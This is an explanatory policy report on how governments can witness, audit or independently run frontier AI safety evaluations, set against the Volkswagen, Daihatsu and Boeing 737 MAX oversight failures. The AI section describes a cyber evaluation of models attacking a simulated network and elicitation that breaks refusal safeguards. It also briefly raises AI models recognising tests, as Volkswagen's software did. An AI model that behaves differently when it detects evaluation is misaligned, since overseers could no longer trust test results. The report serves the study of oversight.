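# Government Witnessing of Developer-Run AI Safety Tests and Independent Government Testing

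## What a government can do when a developer tests its own AI

A safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers run these tests on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much of this testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. In a developer-run test, the company designs, runs and pays for the test, and usually decides for itself what to do about the result.

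A government that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous can read the developer's report, send an official to watch the test, audit the records afterwards, or build its own test. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a public body that builds its own tests. The United States has a smaller centre in the Commerce Department, now called CAISI.

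US federal policy has recently leaned towards trusting AI companies. The Trump administration cancelled earlier requirements that developers share safety test results with the federal government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and in September 2026 it got leading developers to sign a 308-word voluntary pact. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that the pact was "no substitute for hard law". California does have a statute. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the state's approach as a division of labour in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The value of these checks depends on which parts of a test the government can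 access.

### One test: can the model take over a network?

UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates a human would need 20 hours. The testers give a model access to the network, tell it to attack, and count how many steps it completes.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

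The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive software that real companies often have. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in, but could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

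### Seven steps from a risk to a release

A safety evaluation has seven steps: choosing the risk, choosing the model version, building the tasks, running them (here, the ten attempts), scoring the results, choosing what to report, and deciding whether to release the model.

**Choosing the risk.** A tester first has to decide what harm to look for, who might cause it, and what the model would add to it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) calls this risk modelling. It also reports that performance varied greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area doesn't show that a model is safe in the others. A company can avoid a bad result on a risk by not testing for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, criticises the policy proposals of the time for letting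 companies choose their own evaluations.

**Choosing the model version.** One product name can cover many models. Developers save checkpoints, which are states of the model at different points in training, and they keep versions with and without safeguards. A result for one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. With so few attempts, that difference could well be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

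**Building the tasks.** A cheaper design than The Last Ones is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the industry body's member developers, lists the doubts a reviewer should have about such exercises. They may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking. Tasks can also be so easy that they give no warning as a model nears a dangerous level, or so hard that they miss risks within the model's reach. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that if a developer has trained the model on the test material, the model has in effect seen the exam paper beforehand.

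**Running the tasks.** Elicitation is the attempt to bring out everything a model can do in a test, using prompts, tools and further training. Much of this work goes into the harness, which many testers call scaffolding. It is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A harness lets the model run commands, read the output, keep notes and try again, whereas without one it can only write text about an attack. UK AISI's methods also include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks and breaking the safeguards that would make it refuse.

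The effect of these choices can be large or negligible. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on hard tasks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from the customary one million tokens to ten million increased the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 tokens to five million added an average of 11.9 points. Both gains varied widely between models. On a software benchmark and a medical one, the extra tokens added only about 0.3 points. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that the institute had tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that generous limit was too low to show the best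 they could do.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so a token limit that was adequate for last year's model may understate what this year's can do. Allowing more attempts can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit again raised its score to 1.7 times that of its first submission. Poor elicitation usually makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer when the skill being tested is dangerous. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune the harness on the same tasks they later score, which is why UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

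Software can score some tests, for example by counting the steps a model completes in a simulated attack or checking that it has found the flag in a hacking exercise. A written answer about laboratory methods, by contrast, needs a human expert or a second model that works from a marking scheme, and somebody has to compare the second model's marks with those of experts. A score based on few attempts can also mislead. A model that succeeds one time in five on average will fail ten attempts in a row about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so a score of zero out of ten can hide a real capability.

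**Choosing what to report.** An honest writer could report from the same ten attempts at The Last Ones that the model took over the network, that it failed seven times out of ten, or that it got through about two thirds of the attack on average. UK AISI limits this choice through preregistration. Its testers write down the methods, the scoring and the kind of claims they expect to make before they receive a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

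**Deciding on release.** Somebody must decide from the score whether to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards. In 2024 UK AISI wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. Without such a rule, a developer can find reasons to release a model despite a bad score. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that evaluations did not always change what companies released.

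### Six arrangements between a government and a developer

The least demanding arrangement is **reading a report**. The official reads the developer's report on its own test and can ask questions.

In **witnessing**, a government official watches a developer-run test, in person or over a live connection, and confirms that the developer carried it out as specified. The official does not design or run the test.

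In an **audit**, an outside body checks records, procedures and claims against a standard, with or without repeating any test. The Frontier Model Forum describes how audits differ in what they can find. Auditors who replicate a test may discover a programming error in the original, or find that small changes in wording change the score. They need a near-identical model and the exact prompts, which developers often cannot or will not provide. A methodology review checks whether the tasks measure the intended danger without running them, so it cannot catch faults that appear only during the test. A holistic review examines the developer's argument from the scores to the claim that the model is safe. It can expose a gap in the reasoning, but it relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they do work. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels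 of assurance, or justified confidence in a stated claim, according to how much the auditor relies on the company's word.

Under **delegation**, a public agency lets the developer's employees carry out checks in the agency's name. Aviation regulators have long worked this way with aircraft makers. These employees know the product well, but they work for a company that wants approval.

In an **embedded assessment**, outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. They may be government officials or come from a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government.

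In **independent government testing**, a public body chooses or builds the test, runs it on the model and scores it, as UK AISI did with The Last Ones.

| Arrangement | Steps the official sees | Steps the official controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a report | The report itself, and the other steps only as the developer describes them | None |
| Witnessing | The run, and the scoring if it happens in the same session | None, though the official can refuse to confirm the test |
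| Auditing | Records of every step that the developer opens to the auditor | None of the original steps; the auditor may repeat part of the run |
| Delegation to the developer's staff | Whatever the staff pass on to the agency | On paper, the delegated checks; in practice the staff carry them out |
| Embedded assessment | Possibly all seven, if the access is wide enough | Any extra tests that the assessors run themselves |
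| Independent government testing | Risk, tasks, run, scoring and report, all at first hand | Those same five; the developer supplies the model version, and the law settles who decides on release |

Real arrangements mix these forms. An auditor may watch one test and read the documents for twenty others. A government tester may use the developer's tasks because it has no time to build new ones, which leaves it little control over that part of the test.

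### What a witness to the run can vouch for

Suppose Anthropic had run The Last Ones itself, with an official present for all ten attempts. The official could confirm that the attempts took place, that each stopped at 100 million tokens as the written plan required, that no engineer typed a hint, and that the model finished the attack three times. This would rule out an invented result and make it hard to drop a bad attempt from that session unnoticed. The official would also see the part of the test that a reviewer of documents cannot.

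The official could not confirm that the checkpoint on the machine was the one customers would get. Recording a digital fingerprint of the model file and comparing it on release day would help, but the official would have to return to do so. The official also could not tell from the session whether the developer had tried five harnesses the week before and brought the weakest, whether the model had met the tasks in training, or whether a biological risk deserved the day's attention more than a network attack did. The official would also leave before anyone wrote the report or decided on release.

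The token limit illustrates the difficulty. On the FrontierMath problems, McFadyen and colleagues got clearly different results from the same models at one million tokens and at ten million. If a witness had attended a run with a planned limit of one million, the certificate would have been accurate, because the developer would have carried out the test as specified. The fault would have been in the plan, and a witness has no mandate to object to the plan. An expert witness might object anyway, but an official who asks for a higher limit, a better harness or a second checkpoint has begun to design the test, and somebody then has to decide whether the developer must agree.

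Witnessing suits products for which a regulator has already specified the test in detail, because the maker then has little left to decide by the time the official arrives. Regulators have not yet done this for frontier AI safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for these tests did not exist, so whoever writes the test plan makes nearly every choice.

### Who designs, who runs, who pays, who may act

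People often call a test "independent" without saying in what respect. It helps to ask separately who designs it, runs it, pays for it, and may act on the result, because these can be different parties.

A third-party evaluator may design and run a test that the developer pays for. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and call for urgent work on forms of payment that leave auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

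UK AISI is a public body that designs and runs its own tests, so it is clearly independent of the developer on the first three questions, but it is weak on the fourth. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that UK AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. A tester that depends on goodwill for access to the next model can publish a finding, warn ministers and advise the developer, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

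A regulator who witnesses a test before granting a licence can keep the product off the market, but the maker designs, runs and pays for the test. The official with the most power over release may therefore know the least about how the result was produced. In American car safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars itself, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with AI at some length. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators get new powers to scrutinise AI and the option of blocking a release. A good test may have no effect unless the regulator can block a release, but that power does not improve a poor test.

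### The case for the developer and the case for the government

Those who would leave testing mainly to developers argue that developers know their models best, have the computing power and control access. The people who trained a model know how it and its earlier versions behave and how to get the best performance from it. They can also test during training, when a fault is cheaper to fix. Ten attempts by one model at a single task, The Last Ones, can use a billion tokens. The company also has to supply everything on UK AISI's list of what an outside tester needs: a version of the model without its safeguards, the means to train it further, regular talks with the developer's staff, the developer's internal results, and enough time before release. CAISI has 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A government that insisted on doing all the testing itself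 at that scale would probably test late, fail to draw out the model's full abilities, and then officially endorse a score that was too low.

The first argument for government testing is that a public body has no model to sell and loses no revenue if a launch is delayed. UK AISI emphasises this freedom from conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to examine. A state can also draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that outside assessment may help most in highly specialised or classified areas. A government can keep its test questions confidential, which makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass them. But a government tester can still face political pressure. Former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally, and critics feared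 that the centre's findings might be altered or muted to please the industry. Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors be free of political as well as commercial influence, and the same demand applies to a state laboratory.

The two arguments largely concern different steps. The developer's conflict of interest is strongest when it chooses which risk and which version to test, writes the report and decides whether to release the model. None of these steps needs a large computing cluster, so a government could take over several of them while the developer's engineers kept running the machines. Elicitation is harder to divide. The developer is best at it but also has the most reason to stop early, because further effort can only raise the score for a dangerous skill. A government tester has a motive to continue but often lacks the skill, tokens or time. An official who only watches the run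 has no control over how far the developer takes elicitation.

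## Volkswagen and Daihatsu in officially supervised car tests

A car maker cannot sell a new model in the European Union until a public authority has approved it. The authority approves the design, called a type, after tests on a few vehicles that represent it. Lawmakers have specified most of these tests in detail, so car approval is close to the best case for witnessing, but it can still go badly wrong. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. Daihatsu, a Japanese subsidiary of Toyota, altered cars before crash tests and falsified results.

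### How type approval works

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the maker chooses a member state and applies to its approval authority, submitting a folder of data, drawings and photographs that identifies the vehicle. The authority has a technical service carry out the tests. This is a laboratory or inspection body that the authority has designated, and it can be part of the authority or a separate organisation. The maker supplies the vehicles and pays the fees. If the vehicle meets the requirements and the authority has checked that the factory can keep building to the approved design, the authority issues a certificate. Other member states must then let the vehicle onto their markets.

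Since the maker picks the authority, it has a reason to look for a lenient one. The regulation limits this a little by barring a maker from applying in a second country after an authority has refused or withdrawn an approval, or after the maker has pulled out of an application. But the maker can still go to the most lenient authority first.

The regulation's chapter on technical services, *Assessment, Designation, Notification and Monitoring of Technical Services* (2018), divides their work into four legal categories:

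- Category A covers tests that technical services "carry out in their own facilities".
- Category B is "the supervision of the tests, which includes test preparation", at the site of the maker or a third party.
- Category C is the regular assessment of the maker's procedures for keeping production in line with the approved type.
- Category D is "the supervision or performance of tests or inspections" on that production.

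Category A is roughly independent testing, although the maker pays for it and the technical service need not be a public body. Category B is witnessing, and category C is an audit. Category B also covers test preparation, so the inspector's job begins before the test itself.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* also requires technical services to let the authority "witness the performance of the technical service" at any time during type-approval tests. In a category B test, the maker's engineers run the test, an inspector from the technical service supervises them, and an official from the authority may watch the inspector. An inspector who finds that the maker has broken the rules must tell the authority, which must refuse the certificate until the maker has corrected the violation.

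For some technical rules, an authority may designate the manufacturer itself as a technical service. EU Monitor lists the annex to the regulation that sets out these rules. This is delegation, the same arrangement under which Boeing's employees acted for the American regulator on the 737 MAX.

European officials can do more than watch tests. Where a test procedure gives a range of permitted conditions, the technical service may choose any value within the range, so the maker cannot prepare for one exact setting. The authority and the technical service can demand access to the vehicle's software and algorithms. The authority must also refuse a vehicle that passes every test if it finds that the vehicle poses a serious risk to safety, health or the environment. This duty gives an official who sees a fault in the test plan legal grounds to act on it, which ordinary witnessing does not.

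### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's fraud came to light in the United States, which certifies cars under its own rules rather than European type approval. In both systems, though, the main emissions test took place in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds with the car on rollers while instruments measured the exhaust.

By 2012 there were reasons to doubt that such tests predicted pollution on the road. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had driven diesel cars in Europe with measuring equipment on board, and found that they emitted on average four to seven times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, hired a laboratory at West Virginia University to see how diesel cars performed under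 American conditions and standards. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the small project's proposed budget at about 194,000 dollars and the award at about 69,000.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three diesel vehicles, A, B and C, for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. A and C came from ordinary rental agencies and B from a private owner. A and B had the same two-litre engine but different systems for removing NOx. A trapped the NOx in a catalyst, while B injected urea to convert it into harmless substances. C was a larger vehicle with a three-litre engine and a urea system. The team drove each vehicle, with a portable laboratory on board, on up to five routes in California, most of them more than once.

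| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway near Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City driving, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hill route to Mount Baldy | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City driving, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not driven |
| City driving, San Francisco | not driven | 0.815 | 0.053 |
| Official cycle in California's laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |

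*Average NOx in grams per kilometre, as Thompson and colleagues reported it. The legal limit was 0.043.*

On the road, vehicle A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and vehicle B roughly 5 to 20 times. Both then passed the official test on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, with vehicle A at about half the limit and vehicle B at about a third. The team also drove vehicle B nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. It averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so the equipment could control NOx outside a laboratory.

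The study rules out several innocent explanations. None of the vehicles showed a fault code. When the team ran the portable and laboratory equipment together on vehicle B, the NOx readings agreed to within about 10 per cent. Cold engines usually pollute more than warm ones, and the official cycle began with a cold engine while the road tests began with warm ones, so this difference should have made emissions lower on the road.

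The road measurements showed a large discrepancy but didn't prove that anyone had cheated. Vehicle C also emitted about ten times the limit on the hill route, though it stayed close to the limit elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues suggested that B might have done so much worse than C, which used similar technology, because B's catalyst was too small or because its control strategy saved urea so that owners would have to refill less often. They also warned against generalising from three vehicles. Somebody with legal powers had to find out the cause of the discrepancy.

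WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. According to Biodiesel Magazine, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California board began investigating after the university's results and demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, the legal term for designs that switch off pollution controls in normal use. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' NOx emissions on the road at up to 40 times the limit.

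The allegations in September 2015 covered roughly 482,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since 2008, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. They included the Jetta, Golf, Beetle, Passat and Audi A3. The EPA also lists larger Audis, such as the Q7, from model years up to 2016. In January 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, California rejected the company's plan for recalling the two-litre cars, and the EPA agreed that the plan was not good enough, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* (2016).

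Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia team, said that the ICCT initiated the work, the university investigated, and the California board "carried the torch". He added that serendipity played a major role. The detection did depend on luck, because a small research contract happened to include two Volkswagens and California happened to lend its laboratory, so the same cars could be tested both on the road and on rollers.

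### Why a witness would have seen a true pass

An official watching vehicle A run the official cycle in the Californian laboratory would have seen an unmodified production car, a correctly calibrated laboratory and a reading of about 0.022 grams per kilometre. The car did emit that little during the test, so an honest witness would have signed the certificate.

Witnessing the laboratory tests more thoroughly would not have helped. Requiring testers to take cars from the market would not have helped either, because these cars did come from the market. American rules at the time already required some checks on cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but those checks used the same kind of laboratory test. Thompson and colleagues note that no rule required regulators to verify passenger cars' emissions on the road. Vehicle B also ran the European laboratory cycle in California and emitted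 0.037 grams per kilometre in one comparison, less than half the Euro 6 limit of 0.08, so a European inspector would have signed off on it too.

Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise the test cycle because it was fixed and public. AI models that can recognise a test pose the same problem. A regulator can respond by making the test harder to recognise or by searching the product for the code that recognises it.

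In 2014 a European Commission working group was considering random driving cycles in the laboratory and road tests with portable equipment as ways to make the test harder to recognise. Random cycles keep conditions under control, but the car still stands on rollers and nobody steers it, so software could still recognise the test from those signs. A road test removes them, but its results are less repeatable. Vehicle A's NOx emissions nearly doubled between two runs on the motorway route, from 0.41 to 0.81 grams per kilometre. On the second run it met rush-hour traffic and its soot filter went through a cleaning phase, which raises emissions. That variation hardly matters when a car emits 15 times the limit, but it would matter a great deal if a car exceeded the limit by a third and the maker went to court.

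The American regulator, the EPA, chose a test that carmakers could not prepare for. In September 2015 it told them it would add evaluations to its own confirmatory tests to look for defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). A modern car contains so much code that inspecting the software is slower and needs a suspicion to guide it. Access to code is therefore most useful after a road test has produced a result that needs explaining.

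### Daihatsu's altered test cars

Daihatsu's staff tampered with the test cars themselves, rather than building cars that detected a test. In April 2023 the company admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests by altering the door linings of the cars it crashed, so they differed from the cars that customers bought. CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* reports that the April disclosure covered 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia. A second side-collision case followed in May.

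Daihatsu then commissioned an independent committee under Makoto Kaiami to look for more irregularities. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that the committee found new ones in 174 items across 25 categories of test, on top of the two cases that were already public. Together they affected 64 vehicle models and three engines. Fortune (2023) reports that the oldest irregularity dated from 1989, that they became more common from 2014, and that the affected models included cars Daihatsu delivered to Toyota, Mazda and Subaru. Daihatsu stopped selling all the models it had developed and was still producing.

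Kaiami blamed the falsification on pressure for good results, which he told reporters was so strong that people at the manufacturing sites could not report problems to their superiors. Toyota said it knew of no accidents connected with the April disclosure. That is somewhat reassuring, but a falsified test leaves it unknown whether the car is safe.

The committee's totals are by item, test category and model. They do not separate tests that an inspector attended from those that Daihatsu ran alone, so they cannot show how often an inspector attended a test of an altered car and missed the alteration. The scandal is good evidence that a maker can falsify approval tests for decades, but much weaker evidence about how well witnessing works. The problem became public through Daihatsu's own admission and an inquiry it commissioned.

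Falsified results are the easiest kind of cheating for a witness to catch. If the inspector writes down the reading during the test, the maker cannot put a different number in the report without risking discovery. An altered door lining is harder to catch, because an inspector who arrives for the crash sees a real collision and accurate measurements of an altered car. To notice the alteration, the inspector has to compare the test car with the drawings or with a car from the production line, ideally by taking the door apart. Category B mentions test preparation, which gives a European inspector a reason to do this. But approval comes before sales begin, so there may be no ordinary production car to compare with.

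| Check | Falsified result | Altered test car | Car that recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector watches the run | Likely to catch it | Only if the alteration is easy to see | Misses it |
| Inspector also supervises the preparation | Likely to catch it | Fair chance, with a close inspection | Misses it |
| Authority repeats the same test on a car from the market | Likely to catch it if the true result was a fail | Likely to catch it if the alteration changed the result | Misses it |
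| Authority tests a car from the market under changed conditions | May catch it | May catch it | Likely to catch it if the car behaves very differently |

Only the last of these checks would have caught Volkswagen. In the other two cases, the maker can blame the changed conditions for any difference from the original result. A regulator worried about all three frauds therefore needs to repeat some tests exactly and vary others.

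### Checks on cars already on the road

The EU's 2018 regulation, adopted nearly three years after Volkswagen's admission, added several checks on cars already approved. Each member state must have a market surveillance authority, which tests vehicles on sale and works separately from the authority that approved them. The two may belong to the same organisation, but must be managed separately. Otherwise, officials would be checking approvals they had granted themselves.

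The European Union also requires each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country that registers three million vehicles a year must therefore run at least 75 tests, and a fifth of those, 15, must cover emissions. Because Volkswagen's software was part of the design, a suitable road test on a single car could have raised suspicion about all the others like it. The difficulty is choosing the right car and the right test. Under the same rule, 482,000 new cars would require about 12 tests, two or three of them for emissions, and the authority would have to spread its tests over all makers.

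The European Commission must now run tests as well, at its own expense. If it hires a technical service, it cannot use the one that performed the original approval test. It can require makers to supply production vehicles that it has selected, or borrow registered cars with their owners' consent. Borrowing guards better against tampering because the maker has no chance to prepare the car. Makers must also disclose every setting that the Commission needs to reproduce the original test, which makes it harder for them to blame a bad result on a difference in procedure.

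If the Commission finds through these tests that a vehicle does not comply, or that its approval rested on incorrect data, it must start a formal procedure. An approval becomes invalid if it was based on false declarations or falsified results, or if the manufacturer withheld data that would have led to a refusal. The Commission must publish its findings and name the manufacturer. It also reviews the approval authorities themselves, including a random sample of the approvals they have granted, so a lenient authority runs some risk of being exposed.

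On-road emissions tests predate the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) combined road measurements from 15 diesel cars, including the three from West Virginia, covering 97 trips and about 6,400 kilometres. All but one of the parties that supplied the European data belonged to the working group that was then adding on-road tests to European type approval. European officials already knew that laboratory and road results diverged, and the EU later adopted the new tests. Before the Volkswagen case, though, the gap was easier to treat as a flaw in the laboratory cycle than as a sign of deliberate fraud.

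West Virginia's tests showed that measuring ordinary cars on ordinary roads can find a fraud that the official test missed. There is less evidence that the new system, in which 27 national authorities must meet a legal quota of tests, will do the same. The authorities could meet the quota with tests that rarely find anything, and the rules leave them plenty of choice about which cars to pick. Published failure rates alone would not show whether the system works, since a low rate could mean that makers have become honest or that the checks are weak. A better test would be to have a separate team retest some of the cars that national authorities had passed.

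### Approval rules for self-driving cars

A crash test or an emissions cycle measures one narrow thing, but a self-driving system has to cope with children, roadworks, fog and other drivers' mistakes, in more combinations than anyone could stage on a track. If regulators published a short list of scenarios, makers could tune their systems to pass them. Regulators therefore now rely less on a few fixed tests and more on auditing the maker's whole case for safety.

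In June 2026 a United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of checking that vehicles meet them (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two new instruments, Regulation 185, is for approving vehicles. It covers vehicles including cars, lorries and buses, according to the vehicle-rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other instrument is a technical regulation that countries can use as a basis for their national rules.

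The maker does most of the testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes three kinds of test under the technical regulation: computer simulation, closed track and real roads. The maker must then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can drive safely. The maker must also have a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and dealing with hazards and learning from incidents. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that regulation 185 is built around the same two elements.

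The authority mainly audits that material to decide whether the safety case covers the relevant hazards, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the company follows its own procedures. During the drafting, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the working group, told the forum that the texts relied more on the safety management system, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. Such an audit can cover far more situations than an inspector could watch. But it depends heavily on the maker's documents, and Daihatsu's staff falsified documents for decades.

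Any tests in the EU follow the general type-approval rules, so a technical service runs or supervises them and the approval authority may witness the service's work. Officials can also ask the maker to explain how it developed the system. The EU has had specific technical rules for fully automated driving since 2022.

Simulation makes witnessing less useful. An official who watches a simulated drive can confirm that the program ran and that the virtual car stopped for a virtual pedestrian, but the mistakes that matter are likely to be in the simulation itself, which might make the road too dry or the pedestrian too easy to see. To check for such mistakes, the authority can have the same scenario driven on a track and compare the results. ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for transport technology, notes that the UN rules require "credible testing" with virtual tools, and expects this to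 create work for simulation specialists.

Under the EU's general rules, a carmaker must tell the approval authority about any change to the details on which an approval is based, and the authority decides whether to repeat tests or require a new approval. This duty matters more for self-driving cars than it did for door linings, because a software update can quickly change how a car drives.

The UN rules continue to apply after approval, through monitoring of vehicles in service and on-board data recording. Like the West Virginia study, this monitoring covers ordinary vehicles in ordinary traffic. But the West Virginia researchers chose the cars, used their own instruments and published the results without needing Volkswagen's cooperation. Monitoring is a much stronger check if officials can read the recorded data themselves than if the maker decides which incidents to report.

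Adoption in June 2026 did not settle how strictly authorities would apply the rules. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, and said they did not definitively validate the technology. Officials were still drafting guidance on how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies should interpret the requirements and what evidence they should expect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that officials planned to restructure and refine the draft for a meeting in September 2026.

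## Boeing employees acting for the regulator on the 737 MAX

Somebody from outside the company at least supervises most European car tests, but in American aviation an employee of the aircraft maker often approves tests and design documents on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied heavily on such employees when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off new flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know how powerful that software had become.

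### How the FAA delegates its work

American law makes the FAA responsible for approving every new aircraft design but lets it delegate much of the work. The fullest account of how this delegation worked on the MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harsher judgements can be disputed, but much of its factual account rests on Boeing's own emails and other official inquiries.

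In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which a manufacturer runs a unit of its own staff who act for the agency. These staff, called authorized representatives at the time of the MAX, approve documents, inspect parts, carry out or witness tests, and decide whether a design meets the rules. Boeing chose, paid and supervised its representatives.

Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers as its representatives. They might also be company employees, but they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new programme put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists were getting so many inquiries.

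The FAA delegates mainly because it is much smaller than the industry. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee some 1,500 authorized representatives, or about 62 per engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that defends delegation, puts the whole agency at roughly 400 certification engineers against at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Regulators in other countries also delegate, so that they can draw on what manufacturers' engineers know about their own aircraft. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

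The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk items and keep new or safety-critical ones. On the MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It at first kept the safety documents for the new flight-control software but later delegated those too.

### MCAS from the first design to the certificate

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, so Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

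In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated when it should not have, and he described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required anyone to do so.

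At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that staff had decided at the meeting to keep the name, but didn't mention the decision about how to describe MCAS to outsiders.

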